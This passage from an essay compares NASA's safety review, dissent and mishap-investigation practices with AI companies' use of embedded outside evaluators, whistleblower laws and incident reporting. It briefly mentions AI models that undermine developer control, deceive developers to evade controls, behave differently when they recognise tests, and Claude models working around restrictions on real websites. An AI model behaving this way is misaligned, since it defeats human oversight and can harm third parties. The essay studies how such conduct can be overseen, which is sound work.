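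The board also found that the shuttle program paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to be a check on it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, paid directly by headquarters, that would control technical requirements and all waivers but have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA tried more than one system of independent review before settling on the present one in 2006. Officials called technical authorities oversee engineering, safety, and crew health. They usually work at the same center as the project and see it every day, but their supervisors and funding are outside it. If one of them and the project manager disagree about a requirement or waiver, the dispute can go up both chains of command as far as the Administrator. The project may continue at its own risk in the meantime. Where human life is at risk, the manager needs formal agreement from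 the technical authorities and consent from the people who will face the danger.

This goes further than IV&V, because the manager can't simply note the objection and launch. But technical authorities took part in the reviews that cleared Starliner to carry a crew in 2024. NASA as a whole had underestimated the danger from overheating thrusters, and separate supervision doesn't help much when nobody has the data. That August, with much more evidence available, NASA's engineering and safety organizations favored bringing the capsule back empty, and the agency did so.

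The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which the agency founded at Langley in 2003, addresses the problem of evidence more directly because it can do its own tests and calculations rather than review the project's. The Polar Lander's reviewers needed that ability. The center has its own budget and engineers, and brings in specialists from other NASA centers, companies and universities. Any employee can ask it to look into a problem. But it can only make recommendations, so a manager with a deadline can still reject them.

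All of these bodies depend on experienced people. Nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of NASA's civil servants, left under the voluntary departure programs of 2025, though it isn't clear from that figure how many of them did independent reviews. NASA's staff cuts in the 1990s are a worrying precedent. Between fiscal years 1993 and 1999, the agency cut its civil service by 24% while its "faster, better, cheaper" approach tripled the number of programs and projects. NASA later listed the lost knowledge and heavier workload among the difficulties of that period.

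### An advisory panel that can't stop a launch

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. The panel has at most nine members. They examine NASA's programs, hold public meetings and report each year to the Administrator and Congress, but they can't stop a launch or order a test.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was worried about postponed upgrades and the longer term, not the next few flights, and he didn't predict the foam strike that led to the loss of Columbia less than ten months later. After the accident, critics called the panel ineffective, and all of its members resigned in September 2003.

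The panel has probably been most useful for making problems public. At its February 2020 meeting, a member disclosed Starliner's second software error, which could have made the two parts of the capsule collide. In the seven weeks since the flight, NASA and Boeing had publicly discussed only the clock error. The panel was still following Starliner at its June 2026 meeting, where its chair, Susan Helms, warned against cutting the space station's budget because the margin for managing its risks had fallen to "an alarming level", as Spaceflight Now reported. NASA and Congress can't prevent the panel from giving such warnings, though they are free to ignore them.

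### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator Apollo Research had wanted this for some time. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

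Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the first evaluator to receive it. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR accepts no money from frontier AI companies, whose models it tests, and no donations from their employees. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small contract with the European AI Office. The companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, which it relies on for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could therefore somewhat disrupt METR's work by withdrawing that access.

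Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove confidential information. In October METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR states this at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and describes which kinds of evidence are missing. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but outside readers have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

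METR has criticized Anthropic all the same. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other problems. In November, METR reviewed a later report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

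That review appeared nearly four months after July 15. It could improve the next risk report, but it came too late to affect early decisions about those models.

Access also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can verify what it is told. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and other nonpublic evidence, both in writing and verbally. METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game the review. The Polar Lander's reviewers had similarly depended on what Lockheed Martin told them, though the company's mistake was presumably honest.

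### Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI

OpenAI's program gives outsiders less access, although Sam Altman promised them access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

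Evaluators at Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it harder for an engineer to tell them privately that a test went badly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

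Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

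Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The second restriction is more serious for release decisions, because evaluators who found a fault in an unreleased model couldn't warn the public before the launch. They could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report and hear complaints about access. The committee could be an effective check if it used this information well, because it sits above the managers who set the release date.

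Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. The team is looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the fix isn't finished before release, the public will learn of the problem only after the model is out.

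### Government testers

Governments can fund evaluators without relying on donors or companies. The UK government funds AISI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested unreleased models under voluntary arrangements, which developers can decline. Evaluators that are independent of the developer can still face political interference, as the dispute over sharing American models with AISI showed.

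Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because nobody needs the developer's permission to test them. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published its critical findings in 2025. But such an evaluation can begin only after the model is released.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Mostly donors; companies give free model use | Six staff with employee-like access | METR decides its conclusions; Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
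| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Began with philanthropic grants; also offers a monitoring tool | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, with a right to explain their limits | None announced |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models | None in the published terms |
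| AISI | UK government | What developers agree to provide | Its own reports, and summaries in system cards | None under voluntary arrangements |
| CAISI | US government | Voluntary agreements, or downloaded weights | Its own reports on some models | None under voluntary agreements |

### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluator without a veto can still change a model, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear how often this happens.

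For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organizations, going back to March 2023. They extracted 1,120 findings, of which 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model or adding a safeguard, and attributing it to the finding.

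The true response rate is probably higher, because companies can fix a fault without announcing it or without crediting the outsider who found it, and the study would count either as no response. Still, when a finding produces no visible result, the public cannot tell whether the risk remains. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in a slightly wider group, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

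Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. This is less of a problem for NASA's technical authorities, because a manager who disagrees with them has to take the dispute to someone more senior.

### Who counts as independent

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, as much access as a highly privileged employee, and direct contact with the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests. The company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the result. The signatories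 also want evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including through funding that continues if the findings are unflattering.

Some current arrangements don't seem to meet these conditions. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies announced a large partnership in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. Anthropic also holds a small stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, so one of OpenAI's main competitors has a financial interest in an organization with inside access to OpenAI.

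*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations share staff, board members and donors, and that much of the money comes from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in AI risk. Page Hedley, who runs one of the members, was formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators over their ties to the same movement. Evaluators might go easy on a company where they used to work, while donors worried about extinction might prefer alarming results.

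The Forum's written standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with the influence of future access. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if no money changes hands. This objection is harder to answer because a disclosure rule can't remove the incentive.

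Past employment at the company is a weaker objection to a reviewer's independence. Thomas Young, who chaired NASA's assessment of the Mars failures, had retired from Lockheed Martin, but his team still criticized the company's aggressive proposal and its failure to report risks. People who have built a system often know best where to look for its faults. A job offer during an evaluation is much more worrying, and a waiting period before evaluators can join the company would be a sensible protection.

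### Licensed evaluators and pooled money

Licensing is one way to reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they test. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require each AI company to hire one. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Interest in compulsory audits has since grown in California and in dozens of countries, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

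Licensing alone leaves a familiar problem. If developers can choose among several licensed evaluators, the most lenient one may get the most customers.

The other change is pooled funding. Every developer would pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluator and pay it from that fund. The US inspects nuclear plants in a somewhat similar way. Resident inspectors have offices at the plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them, and the plants' owners pay fees to the commission.

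The best evidence for pooled funding comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the central fund alone is unclear.

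Developers' main objection to outside evaluators is that secrets could leak. An evaluator who works at several companies learns things that each would like to know about the others, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. To limit this risk, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A licensed evaluator could also face legal penalties for leaks, and could give its unredacted findings to a regulator, so that someone outside the company would see what it had redacted.

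Expertise is harder to find than funding. Evaluators compete for staff with the companies they evaluate, which can usually pay far more, and a law requiring audits of every major model would increase demand much faster than supply. Pooled funding could pay for better salaries and training, but in the first years a regulator might have to choose between evaluators with ties to the industry and evaluators who don't understand the models well enough.

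Companies also want to decide when and how outsiders take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an approach in which developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what the developers think is most likely to produce useful results. This has some technical justification, because testing a poorly chosen checkpoint can waste everyone's time, but it leaves the decision with the people who have a release date to meet.

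The objection about immature methods is the most difficult. In Gujarat, an inspector could measure the same chimney again and find out who was right, but nobody can yet check the overall safety of an AI model that way. AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, although it thinks they can verify companies' claims and encourage better practice. If evaluators were licensed to declare models safe, they would therefore be promising more than they can deliver, and might give official approval to a rushed release.

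Apollo's proposed design avoids some of this difficulty. The developer would make specific safety claims, such as that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and the evaluators would try to prove or disprove them. They could use logs, experiments and interviews, and would not have to judge the model as a whole.

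## How objections are heard before launch and failures are investigated afterwards

Doubts about a test can stop a launch or release only if they reach someone with the power to decide. NASA has a formal meeting for raising them, the flight readiness review, and a procedure for people who disagree with a decision. If a flight goes wrong, the agency is supposed to classify the event and investigate it. AI developers have some of the same protections, but theirs are newer and mostly less formal.

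### The flight readiness review

NASA typically holds the flight readiness review about two weeks before launch. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes how the teams responsible for the parts of a mission meet in one room, report on their work and end by giving a "go" or "no-go". Engineers have usually resolved the technical questions beforehand, so the meeting is mainly a check on how well they resolved them. More than 100 people took part in the review before the first flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon to the space station, according to NASASpaceflight (2019).

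When NASA's astronauts fly on a company's spacecraft, there are two such reviews. The manager of the commercial crew program chairs the first, and NASA's associate administrator for space operations chairs the second. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) gives the statements that officials sign. The most important are roughly these:

| Official | Statement |
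|---|---|
| Manager of the commercial crew program | The company has certified its spacecraft and rocket, and NASA has approved the hazard reports and the evidence for each requirement |
| Chief engineer | The work meets the engineering requirements for flight safety, and the remaining risk is reasonable |
| Chief safety officer | The same, for safety requirements |
| Chief health and medical officer | The same, for the crew's health and performance |
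| Director of Johnson Space Center | The astronauts are ready, and the company's preparations are acceptable for them |
| Associate administrator for space operations | NASA's astronauts may fly |

At the end of each meeting, the chair polls the members, who are expected to comment on matters outside their own field too. The chair has to consider their answers but makes the final decision. However, the certificate isn't complete until every member has signed it, so a chief engineer who refuses to sign is hard to ignore. The rules are stricter about five minutes before the liftoff of a robotic mission, when everyone polled has to say "go", according to NASA.

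A flight can go ahead with unfinished work. An office that can't sign its statement files an exception describing the open work, the risk and the expected completion date. For each exception, someone must finish the work or the chair must accept the risk before the flight. The review makes a missing test visible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will run it. Managers on Deep Space 2 knew about the deleted impact test and approved the flight without it.

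Still, a readiness review can stop a launch. In February 2009, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery, but engineers were worried about a valve that had broken on the previous shuttle flight. The review lasted almost 14 hours and ended without approval, because the engineers couldn't yet show that another broken valve would do no serious damage. They ran more tests and found a better way to detect cracks. NASA approved the flight at another review two weeks later, and Discovery flew safely in March.

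### How an objection moves upward

Under NASA's rules, someone who hears a decision can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain how this works at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center:

1. The dissenter notifies a technical authority, who is outside the project's chain of command.
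2. The two sides agree on the details of the dispute, and each describes the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them.
3. They identify the specific points on which they disagree, and a manager decides.
4. A dissenter who still disagrees can take the issue to the next level, and eventually to NASA's Administrator.

In the commercial crew program, people at any level can raise a dissent before or during a readiness review. The chair and a representative of the dissenter's organization then jointly present the case to senior managers, which makes it harder for the chair to understate the objection. The managers can still accept the risk and proceed, but the dissent stays on record.

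Dissenters are expected to bring a well-supported argument. This discourages frivolous objections, but an engineer who is worried because nobody ran a test may have no data to bring. Hyde and colleagues complain about "churn", for example when people threaten a formal dissent without filing one, or keep arguing after a manager has accepted the risk. Managers need to be able to end an argument, but an engineer who keeps raising a real problem can look much like one who is just being difficult. NASA forbids retribution for a formal dissent, although it would be hard to prove that someone missed a promotion because of one.

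There is little evidence on how often such procedures change a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found few public success stories among federal agencies' dissent channels. The small number probably understates the channels' value, because managers who settle an objection early have little reason to publicize it. NASA's procedure investigates a dispute and reaches a conclusion. POGO distinguishes this kind of channel from those that only inform leaders of a dissent.

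### Who has to prove what

A readiness review can require the project to show that the spacecraft is safe, or require the objector to show that it is unsafe. This choice matters little when the evidence is clear, but it can decide the outcome when a test is missing. The missing test is a reason to wait if the project has the burden of proof, but it makes a launch more likely if the objector does, because the objector has no result to point to. Managers who skip a test can therefore save time only if they don't have to prove what it would have shown.

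Engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters. On the evening before the launch, they advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest the boosters' rubber seals had been on any earlier flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

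The Columbia accident investigators found the same reversal in 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the shuttle's wing in orbit to see whether the foam strike had damaged it. Managers wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without knowing whether the wing was damaged.

Nobody can prove that a spacecraft is completely safe. If NASA demanded such proof, it would never launch anything, and any engineer could stop a flight by naming an untested possibility. The commercial crew plan instead requires the company to provide evidence that it has met a list of requirements, and senior officials to consider the remaining risk reasonable. In practice, this probably puts the burden of proof on the company for dangers the requirements cover and on the objector for all others. This is a sensible compromise if the requirements are good.

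### What happened to dissent on Starliner

NASA's written rules required Boeing to show that Starliner was ready. But during the 2024 flight, some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, according to The Space Review. Some also thought that forceful managers at NASA and Boeing presented data too optimistically, and saw this as lobbying. The investigators concluded that this had discouraged dissent, and one person they interviewed compared opposing the managers to "pushing a rock uphill".

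The meetings were also badly run. The mission management team published no agenda, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the astronauts would return. The technical teams said they had too little time to analyze the data. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes an official who said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". The investigators also found that NASA officials worried Boeing might leave the program and were reluctant to challenge the company's interpretations.

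NASA's formal dissent process goes up the agency's own chain of command, but much of this conflict was between NASA and Boeing, which helps explain why people saw no clear path for their objections. Under the 2021 plan, Boeing chaired the team that managed Starliner's missions, although NASA kept the authority to accept any added risk to the crew. A NASA engineer might therefore have had to raise an objection first in a meeting chaired by Boeing, which had built the capsule.

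These findings mostly concern the weeks after Starliner docked, so they are weaker evidence about how NASA treated objections before launch. They also come from interviews after the event. The objectors eventually won, and NASA brought the capsule back empty, after the thrusters' failure in flight gave them data that nobody had before launch. Their success could mean the process works even when people are shouting at each other, but an engineer who suspected in May 2024 that the thrusters would overheat would have had a much weaker case.

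### Mishap classes and investigations

NASA classifies a mishap mainly by damage and injury. According to NASA (2014), a Type A mishap, the most serious class, involves at least $2 million in damage, a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of a crewed aircraft or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Type B starts at $500,000 in damage or a permanent partial disability. Type A is broad enough to include Challenger and Columbia as well as a recent wheels-up landing by a NASA research plane in which nobody was hurt. NASA can also use a milder label, the "high visibility close call".

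A mishap's class determines what happens next, and Type A mishaps require an independent investigation. In a 2006 version of its procedures, NASA told investigators to secure the site, preserve evidence, interview witnesses, analyze data, document their findings and make recommendations. The agency records mishaps in a database so that it can follow up on corrections and other projects can learn from what happened.

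NASA publishes such findings less routinely than the Mars reports might suggest. Roulette calls the release of the Starliner findings rare for the commercial crew program. Lori Garver, a former deputy administrator, said that safety and public trust would be higher if earlier administrators had done the same. The investigators made 61 formal recommendations, according to Michigan Public's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). How NASA closes them will matter, because it closed the anomalies from Starliner's 2022 flight without finding out why the thrusters failed.

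### Twenty-one months to classify a flight

NASA classified Starliner's 2019 flight as a close call within three months, but it took 21 months to classify the 2024 flight. NASA OIG blamed the delay on ambiguous requirements for reporting mishaps. Payload reports that the investigators saw arguments for both a Type A mishap and a close call, because Starliner had regained control before docking. NASA chose Type A, citing the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage.

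But doubt about which of two serious categories applied doesn't explain why NASA used neither. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency should have classified the flight earlier, and he acknowledged internal pressure, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner*. The people closest to the program had an obvious reason to prefer a milder label or none.

The first effect was confusion while the astronauts were still in orbit. People at the meetings didn't know, among other things, who would decide on the crew's return. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that a prompt declaration after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication about this.

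The delay also affected what NASA learned. The agency didn't appoint its investigation team until February 2025, eight months after the launch. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that the auditors linked the late classification to "delays, increased costs and potential performance and safety issues on future flights". They didn't estimate the cost of the late classification separately, and the $17 million NASA spent to bring forward SpaceX flights was a cost of Starliner's problems in general.

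A small team spent 2024 revising NASA's mishap procedure, according to the agency's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025), but auditors still wanted clearer rules in June 2026. NASA agreed to clarify them and to record and resolve all the flight's issues in its mishap database. NASA says the advisory panel's annual report recommended requiring that any mishap or high-visibility close call be declared promptly. A deadline would help, and so would letting someone outside the program classify the event.

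### Who can overrule safety staff at an AI developer

OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework allows the board to reverse their decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

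At NASA, the chair of a readiness review can also overrule the experts, but an engineer can take a dispute to officials whose funding and careers don't depend on the project. At a company, almost everyone up to the chief executive has a stake in the release, so the board is the main place to appeal. A developer could easily copy the rest of NASA's process by asking each safety lead to sign a statement about completed tests, recording any dissent, and letting the dissenter present the case to the board.

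Employees who can't get their concerns addressed inside the company may need legal protection to raise them outside it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

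An employee who thinks the tests were rushed usually can't point to a danger on that scale. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, an employee who reports this should be protected. If the company commits only to testing "appropriately", there may be no violation to report. Specific commitments therefore protect employees better, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

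SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof in retaliation disputes. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In POGO's terms, these laws protect people who report a problem. They don't require anyone to settle a technical dispute before a model is released.

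### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

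The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI needs rules about sensitive information because leaked details of an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers. METR also keeps strict levels of confidentiality. A researcher can break such rules while raising a valid safety concern, but a company can also enforce them more strictly against people whose concerns are inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to judge which happened here.

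Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know exactly what was allowed may share less with evaluators to be safe, as the researchers fear. SB 53 may not reassure them much, because the recipients it lists don't include outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what safety staff may tell evaluators without asking first. A review by an independent person would also have made the result easier to trust, whichever side it favored.

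### Reporting AI incidents

The new laws set much shorter deadlines than the 21 months NASA took.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

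However, SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only event it covers before anyone is harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most AI events that, like Starliner's 2024 flight, frightened people but injured nobody would fall outside the definition.

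California also keeps the individual reports confidential, though from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary once a year. Confidentiality makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but a yearly summary won't help another developer avoid the same mistake next month.

Companies can fill some of the gap by reporting failures voluntarily. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Much of this probably didn't meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so the public might never have heard about it without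 the disclosure.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that embarrassed it and for making a change that presumably slowed its own work. But it also investigated itself, rated the harm and chose when to publish. One affected police department called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting its case "unacceptable", Fortune reported. The Starliner case suggests that an organization shouldn't be the only judge of how serious its own mishap was.

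### What an AI mishap board would need

A board that investigates AI mishaps would need the power to open a case without the developer's consent. Damage alone is a poor trigger, because an AI system can come close to causing serious harm without damaging anything. The rules could instead list events that trigger an investigation, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission or disabling its own monitoring. Someone outside the company should classify the event's severity within a fixed number of days. If the evidence were unclear by then, the more serious class would apply until the developer showed otherwise.

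NASA's investigation procedure begins by securing the site. The AI equivalent is to keep the exact checkpoint, the instructions it received, the records of its actions and the settings of any monitor. Developers routinely delete or overwrite some of this, so the duty to preserve it has to start immediately. People investigating an AI failure would have one advantage over NASA's investigators, because they could run the same checkpoint through the same situation thousands of times, whereas NASA could not repeat the Mars Polar Lander's landing. However, a model might behave differently if it recognized the replay as a test.

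Computer records also wouldn't show why people skipped a test or ignored a warning. The Starliner investigators learned from interviews that dissent had been discouraged. An AI board would need to interview employees despite their confidentiality agreements and protect them from retaliation. Companies would cooperate more readily if the board looked for causes rather than blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents this way. Courts can't use its conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and companies help with the technical work. The NTSB can't regulate anyone, but the Department of Transportation has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

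The board should publish its findings even if it has to remove some technical details. Readers can still learn a great deal from the redacted Starliner report about how decisions went wrong. The public also needs to know what happened to each recommendation. Given Starliner's history, a developer shouldn't be able to close an item just because the problem has stopped appearing. It should have to show that it found the cause or name the person who accepted the risk of not knowing it.

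Speed would be a bigger problem for a board investigating AI failures than it is for NASA. The Starliner investigation took about nine months, and at its recent pace OpenAI would put out roughly ten more releases and updates in that time. The board would therefore have to publish early findings and finish the rest later, as NASA did after losing the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The investigators published their first report within seven weeks so that the Mars Polar Lander's team could use it before the landing in December.

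## Who can make a developer wait

A review board can ask for another month of testing, but someone needs the power to make the developer wait. NASA has this power mainly because it owns its planetary spacecraft, writes their requirements and pays for their tests. It can also keep a finished spacecraft on the ground, as it did with Psyche in 2022.

### NASA as a buyer

NASA gave up part of this power when it started buying flights on capsules that Boeing and SpaceX own. It can still refuse to put astronauts on board, but if it wants a test that the fixed-price contract doesn't require, it has to persuade the company or pay for a change.

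NASA's refusal can hold a company back only to the extent that the company needs NASA's business. SpaceX has taken private crews into orbit on flights that didn't need NASA's approval. Starliner has flown only for NASA, so NASA's refusal keeps it from carrying crews.

NASA has used this power since Starliner's 2024 flight. Boeing's original contract included six operational missions with astronauts. According to The Space Review, in November 2025 NASA changed the first to a cargo flight and kept three crewed flights after it, with options for two more. NASA could be this firm because it could use SpaceX's capsule instead. It had that alternative because it had wanted two suppliers, a goal that had also made managers too tolerant of Starliner's risks.

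NASA has weakened its bargaining position in other ways. It hasn't bought enough flights to fully crew the space station through 2030, so it still needs more from Boeing or SpaceX. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had authorized further Boeing flights too early, before anyone knew whether they would take place, and questioned $127.9 million in payments. A buyer that pays before certification has less to withhold if the tests go badly.

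AI developers have no customer like NASA that can make them wait. They choose their own release dates, write their own requirements and sell to millions of people. Much of the outside pressure on them is to go faster, because they fear competitors will overtake them.

### The race argument

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models in a market worth 100. If they release together, each earns 50. If one cuts its tests and releases first, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Cutting tests also costs a company 20 on average, in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

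| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 60 |
| A cuts tests | A earns 60, B earns 20 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

A earns 10 more by cutting its tests, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cut their tests and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

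In the table, releasing first gains a company 30, so cutting tests is no longer worthwhile once it costs more than 30. A large fine or the loss of a major customer could raise the cost that far. The dilemma also disappears if the first company to release gets only 60 of the 100, because it would then spend 20 to gain 10. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a delay of several weeks isn't always ruinous. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so even companies with no reason to race may test less than the public would want.

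Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a more dangerous race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four assumptions:

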